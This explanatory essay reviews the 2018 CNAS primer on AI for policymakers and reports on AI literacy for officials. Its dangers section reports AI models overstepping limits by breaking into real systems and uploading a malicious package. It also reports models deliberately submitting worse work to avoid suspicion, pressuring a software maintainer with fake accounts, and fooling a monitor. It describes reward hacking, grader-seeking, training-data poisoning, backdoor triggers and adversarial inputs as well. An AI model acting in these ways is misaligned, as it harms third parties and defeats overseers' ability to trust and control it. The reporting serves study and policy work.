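# "Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know": the 2018 CNAS primer and AI literacy for officials

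## What is the primer, and how does it explain AI?

*Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled *What Every Policymaker Needs to Know*, is a short introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for officials who work on national security. Paul Scharre and Michael C. Horowitz wrote it, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 19 June 2018. The primer has no equations and assumes no technical background. Most of it explains how AI systems learn and how they fail.

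### The authors, the preface and the task force

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007 as a bipartisan nonprofit. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the centre takes no institutional positions, so the views in the primer are its authors' own. Many CNAS staff have come from government posts or gone on to them, and the primer's three authors have all worked in the Pentagon.

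Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013. According to his CNAS staff page, *Paul Scharre*, he led the working group there that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. By 2018 he was running the technology and national security programme at CNAS. CNAS (2021) announced his promotion to vice president and director of studies that April, and he is now executive vice president.

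Horowitz was a professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania in 2018 and has also been an adjunct fellow at CNAS. According to his curriculum vitae, the University of Pennsylvania's *Michael Horowitz* (2024), he was a deputy assistant secretary of defense and head of the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities from April 2022 to August 2024. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Rules of Engagement* reports that in that post he wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which some 58 countries, but not China or Russia, had joined by November 2024. He has since returned to the university, where he directs Perry World House, its centre for global affairs. *Michael Horowitz Bio* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, also lists him as a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations.

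Robert Work, who had been chief executive of CNAS and then deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, wrote the preface. He begins with the public's fear, learned from films such as *Metropolis* and *The Terminator*, that intelligent machines will enslave or kill people, and the newer worry that they will take people's jobs. He contrasts these fears with the prospect of better medicine, safer cars and new wealth. He presents the primer as groundwork for a CNAS task force on AI and national security, which he co-chaired with Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University.

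The task force began work on 15 March 2018, with Scharre as its executive director. It aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI research, help the federal government use the technology, keep security uses safe, and prepare for malicious ones. In CNAS's *Transcript* (2018) of the launch, Work gave the group 18 months, compared AI with the space race and argued for a national AI agency. By March 2020 both chairmen also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) lists Work as the commission's vice chairman. The CNAS project had by then produced a national strategy, CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019). In its foreword Work told anyone looking for a primer to look elsewhere, and the first endnote cites the 2018 primer.

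Work's preface describes a broader report than the one published in June. It says the report will explain AI's language and ideas, survey security applications, discuss strategic competition, and consider the indirect effects on global security. The primer explains the language and ideas but only touches on the rest. Two companion reports followed in July, and Scharre and Horowitz co-wrote both with others. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), published on 10 July, covers the applications and the wider economic and social effects. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published on 25 July, covers the rivalry between states. The 25 July report mentions safety concerns "outlined in a previous section", but that section is in the primer. CNAS seems to have split one long report into three and left the preface on the first.

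### From written rules to learning

Scharre and Horowitz compare AI with the steam engine and electricity. Those technologies produced special-purpose machines that replaced physical labour on specific tasks, and AI produces machines that do the same for mental labour. They define AI as the field devoted to making machines intelligent, and intelligence as a system's ability to find the best course of action towards its goals in a wide range of environments. That definition of intelligence fits poorly with the rest of the text, which describes all existing systems as unable to handle a wide range of environments.

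Early AI consisted largely of "expert systems", programs that followed instructions a person had written for each situation. The primer illustrates the limits of this approach with the task of writing rules that tell an apple from a tomato. Both are round, red and shiny with a green stem on top. A small child can tell them apart at once, but few adults could write down how. Machine learning avoids this problem because nobody has to write the rule. The program uses data or feedback to adjust itself until it performs well at a goal.

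In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled data. A programmer supplies many pictures marked "apple" or "tomato", and the program finds patterns that separate the two groups, which it can then use to sort unlabelled pictures. This takes a lot of data. ImageNet, which researchers used to train and compare such programs, held more than 14 million labelled images, and by 2016 machines had passed the human score on its benchmark.

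Unsupervised learning uses data without labels. In the primer's example of fraud detection, a program receives a bank's transactions, each with its time, amount and sender, and groups similar ones together. Somebody can then look into any payment that fits no group. Such a payment is unusual, but it may or may not be a crime. This distinction matters to an agency that acts on such alerts, and Scharre and Horowitz write only that the outliers "may be" fraudulent.

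In reinforcement learning, a program learns from feedback from its surroundings, much as a person learns from touching a hot stove. The AI company DeepMind used this method on 49 Atari video games. Its program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. It tried moves and became more likely to repeat those that raised the score. It learned to play more than half of the games near or above human level.

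Neural networks can learn in any of these ways. A network consists of artificial neurons in layers. For image recognition the pixels go in at one end, signals pass through "hidden" layers in the middle, and a label comes out at the other end. A network with several hidden layers is "deep", hence deep learning; some have more than 150. Scharre and Horowitz explain that learning means adjusting the weights of the connections between neurons, and leave it there. The missing step is not hard. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function:

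output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training usually begins with random weights. The program measures the error E between the network's answer and the right one, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size. After millions of steps, the network can tell apples from tomatoes using a "rule" that consists of a long list of numbers no person wrote.

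The last method the primer describes is the generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks. One produces fakes, such as pictures of dogs, and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. Each improves by competing with the other. Scharre and Horowitz write that the method had already produced "deep fakes" that people could not distinguish from real pictures, audio and video. Three weeks later, in CNAS's companion report of 10 July, they and their co-authors write that forged audio and video still look and sound "noticeably wrong even to untrained individuals", and are probably less than five years from fooling them. An official who read both reports could not tell whether forged audio and video were already good enough to deceive people.

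### What the games showed

Games take up a good part of the primer, because researchers had long used them to measure progress and because the size of a board game can be measured. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. A machine won the world championship in 1994, and in 2007 researchers solved the game by calculating the best move for each of the roughly 10¹⁴ positions that mattered. Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, which is too many to solve, so a chess program needs heuristics, general rules for choosing a good move without examining everything. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

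Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, and the approach that had worked for chess was not enough. DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo on 30 million moves by human players, which is supervised learning, and then had it play against itself, which is reinforcement learning. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and beat the earlier version by 100 games to none. AlphaZero followed in December 2017. It learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, and needed four hours of self-play to become superhuman at chess.

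Other games were hard for reasons besides size. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* depends on puns and riddles. IBM's Watson won it in 2011, which Scharre and Horowitz attribute partly to its speed on the buzzer. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and a program called Libratus beat leading professionals in 2017. That same year, an OpenAI program beat top players in one-on-one matches of Dota 2, a fast computer game in which both sides act at once.

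The later examples are linked by self-play. A program that learns from human examples is limited by their quality, while one that plays against itself makes its own data, which get better as it improves. The primer takes this point from OpenAI and builds on it with a rule of thumb that machine learning can sometimes match or exceed people at a task that has a clear measure of success, a sufficiently bounded set of options, and training data, whether real or synthetic (produced by simulation).

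This rule of thumb is probably the most useful sentence in the primer for an official, because it can be turned into questions for a contractor. Take radio jamming, which the July 10 report proposes as a task for self-play, with one program trying to get a signal through while another tries to block it. Success is easy to measure as the share of the message that arrives. There are many options, but they are limited by the frequencies, power levels and timings a given radio can use. A simulator can also supply as many rounds as the budget allows. Jamming therefore looks like a good candidate, but the simulator is the weak point. In it, the program plays against another copy of the same sort of program, not a foreign army's equipment, and skill against one may not carry over to the other. The official should therefore ask not only whether synthetic data exist, but also how closely they resemble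 real data.

Machine learning is less suited to detecting money laundering, another application in the July report. The report cites a United Nations estimate that law enforcement seizes only 1 percent of criminal funds. Most laundering is therefore never labeled, and a program that learns from known cases learns the behavior of criminals who were caught. It could still reduce false alarms, which the report counts among the main benefits, but nobody could say with confidence how much crime it missed.

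### Errors and omissions

Most of the primer's technical account holds up as an introduction. Some of the slips would mislead a reader who took them literally.

The primer's worst error is in how it classifies neural networks. Scharre and Horowitz correctly define deep learning as a type of machine learning that uses neural networks. Shortly afterwards, they say that not all AI uses machine learning and list other forms of AI, starting with neural networks. An official who remembered the list but not the definition might think that a product "based on neural networks" raises no questions about training data, when those are the first questions to ask.

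The primer also causes a smaller confusion by using the word "algorithm" in two senses. It describes DeepMind's Atari program as "a single algorithm", then says three sentences later that "a different algorithm" had to learn each game. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first refers to the learning procedure and the second to the trained network. DeepMind used the same procedure for every game but ran it afresh each time, producing a separate network for each game.

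The primer also gets its arithmetic on Go wrong. It describes Go as roughly 10¹⁰⁰ times more complex than chess, but its own figures, 10¹⁷⁰ for Go and 10⁴⁰ or 10⁵⁰ for chess, give a ratio of 10¹³⁰ or 10¹²⁰. The stated ratio is therefore too small by a factor of at least 10²⁰. No policy depends on this, and the correct number if anything strengthens the argument that nobody can solve Go by brute force.

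The primer's account of Dota 2 matters more. Scharre and Horowitz write that OpenAI trained its program as DeepMind had trained the first AlphaGo, first on human play and then by self-play. But ten months earlier, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement of 11 August, had reported that the bot learned from scratch by self-play, without imitating human players. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a fuller post published five days later, adds that the engineers did a small amount of what they called coaching: they chose which sets of items the bot could buy, and they trained one opening manoeuvre separately. Neither involved learning from records of human games. A later OpenAI post about the five-player version repeats that the earlier bot did not start from human replays.

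The mistake may come from the August 16 post itself, which the primer quotes on the benefits of self-play. Near the end of the post, OpenAI discusses its next project, a team of five bots, and suggests starting by copying human behaviour, for which it had already collected 5.8 million expert games. This proposal is easy to misread as a description of the bot that had just won. A reader misled by the error would wrongly think that a machine needed human examples to get started at a game this messy. The difference matters to a defence planner because it affects whether a rival without a store of human data can build such a system.

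The primer mentions neither transformers nor large language models. A transformer is a neural network design that weighs how much each part of a text bears on every other part. A large language model is a network, now nearly always a transformer, that learns from vast amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Google researchers had published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model on 11 June 2018, eight days before the primer came out. It would be harsh to blame two security specialists for missing this, since few people in the field saw where transformers would lead. The primer's examples, from image recognition to board games, were widely discussed in 2018.

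The omission leaves a gap in the primer's account of learning. The first stage of training a language model doesn't fit neatly under either "labelled" or "unlabelled" data, because the model learns to predict the next word and the correct answer is already in the text. Developers then typically add supervised learning from examples of good answers and reinforcement learning from scores. A reader who knows the primer's categories can follow these later stages, but has to learn about the first and largest one elsewhere.

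The rule of thumb still applies to the task a language model trains on. Predicting the next word meets all of the conditions because it has a clear measure of success, a bounded set of options (the vocabulary) and an enormous supply of data. Drafting a diplomatic cable meets hardly any of them, yet a model trained to predict the next word can do it. Scharre and Horowitz assumed, as nearly everyone did, that the task a machine trains on is the same as the task it performs.

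### The claim that AI is narrow

That assumption underlies the primer's central claim that current AI systems are "narrow". Their expertise is confined to a single domain, while hypothetical "general" systems could apply theirs more widely. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate the difference with a parent who makes coffee, takes a call from work, then puts shoes on a toddler and gets her into the car, moving between tasks in a way no machine could.

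This was a fair description of AI in 2018. AlphaZero had to learn each of its three games separately, so a version that had mastered chess could not play Go. Networks trained on a second task tended to lose their ability to do the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The Dota bot was narrower than its victories suggested. OpenAI let visitors at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against it, and some won with odd tactics of a kind it had not encountered in training.

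Scharre and Horowitz wrote that machines lacked general-purpose reasoning "at least for now", and in the closing pages they named progress towards more general systems as a key uncertainty. They also reported two early signs of such progress. Google's translation program could translate from Portuguese to Spanish after training only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. In February 2018 DeepMind had trained one system on 30 tasks in a simulated world, and practice at some of them improved its performance at others.

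The change came faster than a reader of the primer would have expected. A guide for policymakers from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, dates it to 2021, when a Stanford institute wrote of a "paradigm shift" to what it called foundation models, large systems that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Most officials noticed in 2022, little more than four years after the primer, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational program that was helpful across a wide range of subjects. According to another Mercatus Center text, ChatGPT took the public and policymakers by surprise.

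As of December 2026, the statement that AI systems are narrow is no longer true of the leading ones. The same model can translate a document, write and test software, prove theorems and answer questions about a contract without being retrained. One of the primer's tests was whether a system could tell a coherent story about a scene. An image recognition system of 2018 could name the objects in the scene but would struggle to explain what was going on. A general-purpose model now does this routinely, and gives a plausible account of why the people in the picture are acting as they are. The example of the toddler's shoes is different because it requires both switching between tasks and handling the physical world. Language models can now switch between tasks, but it does not follow that a robot can handle the physical world.

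Narrow systems are still in use. A fraud detector that sorts bank transactions can still do only that job, as can an image classifier of the kind the Pentagon used in 2018 to sort drone video. The primer's description fits these systems as well as it did then, but an official today has to find out which kind of system is being discussed before applying that description. Broader systems are also not necessarily more reliable. Scharre and Horowitz attribute sudden failure in unfamiliar conditions to narrowness, but a model that can attempt almost anything will also be used in more conditions that nobody tested.

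## Which dangers does the primer describe, and has its list held up?

Much of the second half of CNAS's primer describes how AI systems go wrong. Scharre and Horowitz discuss accidents and attacks together because military and intelligence systems have enemies who look for weaknesses. Most of the failures they list still occur in 2026, and several have become harder to deal with. The list also leaves out some dangers that now worry governments.

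### Changed conditions and unrepresentative data

The first danger the primer describes is brittleness. A system learns patterns under one set of conditions and has no understanding of the wider situation, so it may not detect when those conditions no longer hold and will keep producing answers that are wrong. Scharre and Horowitz write that such systems can go "from super smart to super dumb in an instant". They give no example at that point, but Missy Cummings does in Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, a collection of essays on AI and international security. She describes an image classifier that, when shown a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine at odd angles, mistook them for things like a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled.

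AI failures often start in the training data. A system "overfits" when it matches its training examples too closely and misses the general pattern. It can also learn well but still fail because its training examples differ from what it later has to handle. Scharre and Horowitz mention the voice assistant Alexa, which searched for adult content after a toddler asked for a children's song. Training it on recordings of more small children might have prevented that. The problem is harder for armed forces, because they cannot collect data from a war they have not fought. Exercises leave out much of the confusion of combat, and the gap in the data may go unnoticed until the fighting starts.

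Scharre and Horowitz define bias broadly, as a deviation from a standard, so a chess program that learned from human games counts as biased if it favours moves that people find easy. With so broad a definition, they say little about discrimination beyond remarking that some biases may have "moral connotations", and they give no example. Horowitz and colleagues later gave one, a study which found that software for predicting whether offenders will reoffend was 45 percent more likely to give higher risk scores to black defendants than to white ones. Officials in policing or border control have more reason to worry about this kind of bias than about the kind in the chess example.

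General-purpose models are also brittle, but their failures are less predictable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these models' abilities "jagged" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but in February they still struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic mistakes in a long task. A system's success at a hard task is therefore poor evidence that it can do an easier one.

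### Goals that leave something out

A learning system acts to maximise its objective function, the formula that scores its behaviour. If the formula omits something the designer cares about, the system may damage it. Scharre and Horowitz call this a negative side effect. They borrow the thought experiment of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody programmed it not to. Their real-world example, which they qualify with "if true", is YouTube, where outside researchers claimed that the recommendation system pushed viewers towards extremist videos because inflammatory material kept them watching.

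In reward hacking, a system achieves its stated goal without doing what the designer wanted. One program played a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a place where the targets kept reappearing. A Tetris program paused the game before the last brick fell, so it never lost. Another program deleted the files containing the correct answers and received a perfect score.

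The primer applies both ideas to a system that defends a network against malware. It covers the example in a few lines, but the example repays a closer look. Suppose the system's score depends only on the number of infections each month:

score = −(infections)

Ordinary filtering might let five infections through, for a score of −5. The system could instead learn that people introduce most of the malware and lock them out, which might leave one infection and a score of −1. It could also take the computers offline, which prevents all further infections and earns a perfect 0. Filtering scores lowest of the three, although it is the only option an official would accept.

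Locking people out is a side effect. The network really is cleaner, and the harm falls on something the score ignores, the staff's ability to work. Taking the computers offline is reward hacking. The designer counted infections as a sign of how well the system was defending a working network, and now there is no working network to defend. The line between the two is thin, since going offline also stops people working, and one change to the formula helps with both:

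score = −(infections) − c × (hours of work lost)

If c is 0.01 and either drastic step loses 10,000 hours of work, filtering scores best, at −5 against −101 and −100. Setting c at 0.01 treats one infection as equal to a hundred lost hours, a policy judgement that an engineer will make by default if no official does. Even with c set, the system might keep the recorded lost hours low without letting anybody work.

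Unlike the boat-racing program, some recent models reason about the process that scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far this "grader" influences what a model does. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version further on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job.

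The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. OpenAI did not release these versions, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Still, the result shows a problem that the primer's examples do not. Anyone watching the boat could see that it was going in circles. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour looks the same as one that does what its developer intends, until earning the reward conflicts with the developer's intent.

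### Behaviour that nobody foresaw or can explain

Users cannot always predict what a complex system will do, and often they do not need to. The designer of a chess program does not know which move it will play next, because the program is built to choose its own moves. The danger is that a system will do something nobody wanted. The primer gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software made 4 million erroneous trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $460 million.

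Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that Knight's algorithms were simple and used no machine learning. The case is weaker than that concession suggests, because the cause was an ordinary software fault. According to the law firm WilmerHale, a router containing discontinued code sent out the flood of orders while trying to fill 212 small ones. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. The case therefore illustrates a problem of supervision more than one of prediction, since staff received a warning in time but did not treat it as one.

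Explaining a system's behaviour can be hard even after it has acted. With hand-written rules, an investigator can trace an action back to a rule. A neural network has only its weights, so it may correctly label a picture of a school bus without anyone being able to tell which features determined the label. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a doctor will want to know which signs led to a diagnosis.

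Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, but it is hard to know whether to believe it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this problem in 2026 after discovering four incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

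Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, so in July Anthropic said that the model had apparently mistaken real targets for part of it. In September the company withdrew that explanation, having found that what the model wrote about its beliefs did not account for what it did. Its researchers had restarted the model at various points in the record and changed the evidence in front of it. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

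Anthropic's researchers also examined activity inside the network, but it gave only weak evidence of what the model "really" believed. An official given a model's own explanation of a decision should therefore ask whether anyone has checked it by changing the facts and rerunning the model.

### Machines among machines, and among people

Some accidents happen even when every part works as its owner intended. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to about $23.7 million. Suppose, for illustration, that one bot always charges 1 percent less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25 percent more than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or 1.2375, so 58 rounds take a $100 book past $23 million. Testing either bot alone would not reveal the problem.

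Trading programs interact in a similar way and cause "flash crashes", sudden falls in share prices. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading in a share if its price moves too fast. They tripped more than 1,200 times on one day in 2015. Scharre and Horowitz fear the same kind of spiral in cyberspace or electronic warfare, where rivals have no reason to show each other their algorithms. They do not suggest who could impose a similar safeguard on two hostile states.

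Other accidents come from a misunderstanding between user and machine. The primer's examples are Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed everyone on board, and a Tesla that crashed on Autopilot in 2016 and killed its driver. Scharre and Horowitz write that observers tend to blame the operator in such cases, but that the real fault lies in the interaction between operator and machine, because the people in charge did not understand the information the system gave them. They expect this to be a particular problem in government, where one person may design a system, another may decide to field it and a third may have to use it.

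### Attackers

An opponent can cause many of these failures on purpose. One way is data poisoning, or corrupting the material a system learns from. The primer's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating racist and antisemitic language within a day of joining Twitter.

Adversarial inputs work on a system that has finished learning. Where training adjusts the weights to reduce the error E, an attacker can do a similar calculation on the input x and push the error up:

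new x = x + ε · sign(∂E/∂x)

If every pixel changes only slightly in the direction that confuses the network, a person may see no difference in the picture. An attacker can often fool a network without access to its internals by training a copy on its answers, finding a picture that fools the copy, and using that picture on the original. Researchers have made one classifier mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and another read a stop sign with a few stickers as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Scharre and Horowitz warn that an enemy could make a machine mistake a tank for a school bus, or a school bus for a tank.

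Poisoning has become easier in one respect since 2018. Scharre and Horowitz imagined an attacker who gains access to the training data, but developers now train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can post. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They found that 250 planted documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, though 100 were not. For the largest model, that was 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to plant a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made bigger models harder to poison.

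Poisoned training data can do more than make a model produce gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, taught models that operate a computer to download and run an attacker's program. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in ordinary work. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the early training text and kept the later training clean. Given 32 attempts at each test request, their largest model issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7 percent of the requests, compared with 13.1 percent for the smallest. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued it, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests. An agency that bought such a model and checked only how well it did its job would therefore find nothing wrong. The largest model had only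 4 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, but the attack worked better as the models grew.

### Dangers missing from the list

The primer's list covers systems that fail their owners but leaves out systems that work as intended for criminals. The primer does mention automated spear phishing, the mass production of fraudulent emails tailored to their targets, but as an example of what autonomy is good for. It mentions deepfakes to illustrate a training method. The omission partly reflects how CNAS divided up its work, since the task force had malicious uses on its agenda. Bengio and colleagues make malicious use one of their three main categories of risk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.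 The people behind them were all trying to use Claude, whereas in 2018 they would have needed a different narrow system for each purpose.

The primer also assumes that a system will behave in a realistic test as it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Højmark and colleagues saw this in their own field. When an experimenter stated what a grader wanted, some models treated the statement as a trap and gave the answer they expected the evaluators to prefer. Partly for this reason, the researchers used training instead to instill beliefs about what the grader wanted.

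The primer also omits deception. The program that deleted the answer files did not try to hide it. By contrast, Højmark and colleagues cite a case, documented by Anthropic, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Models have also tried to deceive outsiders. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards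 against cyberattacks, so that rate is weak evidence about everyday use.

### Fielding flawed systems

Scharre and Horowitz expect responsible governments to use AI before researchers have solved these problems. People still use computers even though hackers can break into them and some breaches have had serious consequences. AI is likewise attractive because it is useful despite its vulnerabilities. They call this the "capability-vulnerability tradeoff" and conclude that officials must know the flaws and limit the damage, because flawed systems will be used anyway. This is the closest the primer comes to an argument for AI literacy.

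This forecast has held up. AISI observes that people increasingly use models for long tasks without human supervision. But the forecast is incomplete as advice, because AI's overall benefits don't show whether a particular use is worth the risk. For example, an official could accept image recognition for sorting photographs but refuse it for choosing targets.

The primer makes one firm recommendation, that the US government should invest more in AI safety, but it names no sum or agency. Horowitz and colleagues want more money for programmes such as GARD, a Pentagon research effort to make AI harder to deceive, and they mention TrojAI, an intelligence-community project to detect models that have learned from poisoned data. The results on poisoning suggest that this research was worth funding and is unfinished.

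For systems already in use, Scharre and Horowitz recommend realistic testing and human supervision. Testing has helped most when testers already knew what to look for. Anthropic found no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins in its pre-release checks. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by permitted means. When it later built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably inflated because the software running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour.

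Supervision is harder than the primer suggests. Scharre and Horowitz write that human supervisors can stop a system when it starts to fail, but their own cases show that this can go wrong. The pilots of flight 447, which crashed, were supervising an automated aircraft. The primer also acknowledges that machines in cyberspace may do harm before anyone can react, and the remedy it describes for flash crashes was a second machine rather than a human supervisor.

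Systems that work alone for hours also produce a large amount of activity to review. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. To look for other incidents, the company searched about 481 million records of model activity. Software picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them because there were too many for staff to read.

The reviewing software can also be fooled. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about half. Newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. When a contractor promises human supervision, an official should ask how much of the system's activity a person will see and how that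 part is chosen.

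## Why should officials understand AI themselves, and does it improve their decisions?

CNAS's primer tells officials to know AI's dangers and reduce them, but does not explain why they could not leave this to specialists.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at Perry World House, made the fuller case for AI literacy among officials in *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* (2020), published in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They wrote it in response to a call for ideas from the heads of NSCAI, one of whom was Robert Work.

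### The case for literacy

Horowitz and Kahn argue that military leaders, politicians and appointees will decide whether to fund, buy and use AI, though most of them have no technical training. Without basic knowledge, these officials won't know what to ask or which of their problems AI could help with, and they may overestimate how well they understand it. The government should hire more experts, they say, but experts "won't be everywhere at once", so officials also need some knowledge of their own, which education can supply.

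The article's example is New York, where the city council voted in December 2017 for a task force on the algorithms the city used. One council member said of them, "I don't know what it is. I don't know how it works." The example only partly supports the argument, because the member knew enough to demand an inquiry. The member also did not know which factors went into the algorithms, and no course would have revealed them if the city kept them secret.

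The safest part of the argument is the claim that officials are the ones who make decisions about AI. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a June 2026 article in Transformer, reports that legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills since the start of the year. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the publication that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Congress also has to write more detail into its laws than it used to. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Supreme Court has limited federal agencies' power to fill gaps in broadly worded laws.

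Officials could perhaps rely on experts instead of understanding AI themselves. Governments approve medicines and aircraft without expecting ministers to know pharmacology or aerodynamics, because a specialist agency tests each product. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is more like electricity than a single product, and will become part of decisions across government, including many that nobody thinks of as technical. They want at least one AI expert on every senior leader's staff, but doubt that one person could keep up. Their argument is more persuasive for a defence department that uses AI in hundreds of places than for a committee with months to consult on one bill.

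### How much should an official know?

Horowitz and Kahn ask officials to know much less about AI than an engineer does, though more than the word "baseline" suggests. Officials should understand the principles behind algorithms, the main ways they fail, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to defer too readily to machines. They should understand that AI changes existing systems and is not a "widget to bolt on". They should also follow other countries' AI research, regulation, funding and training. Officials don't need to know how to build or repair a system because their job is to decide whether to buy it, where to use it and what evidence to demand first.

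At one point the article sets a far higher standard, saying that people cannot guard against a technology's dangers unless they "fully understand" it. Nobody could meet that standard for a large neural network, not even the engineers who train it.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest teaching officials through examples of successful and failed uses, training about automation bias, and a basic "coding 101". The coding is the weakest suggestion. Writing a short program mostly teaches how a computer follows written rules, but the primer's main lesson is that machine learning does not work that way. An official who has to judge a trained system would learn more from an hour on data and error rates.

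### Does a little knowledge make people defer more?

Horowitz and Kahn later tested part of their argument. They theorized that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to trusting it the right amount. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their competence.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures in which the aircraft was partly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether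 the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They also scored each person's background in AI based on a short quiz, experience with software, and how much the person had heard about AI.

The table shows the estimated chance that a person changed an answer after advice from the AI.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
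|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures fit the theory that people with a little knowledge defer more than people with none. The evidence that experts defer less than novices is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn fitted a curve to the combined score b, which runs from 0 to 1. It gives the log-odds of a change, which is another way of expressing its probability:

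log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

The curve peaks at b = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The 16 percent in the table matches the curve's value at b = 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where the curve gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for somebody with no background. The sample also had few real experts, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

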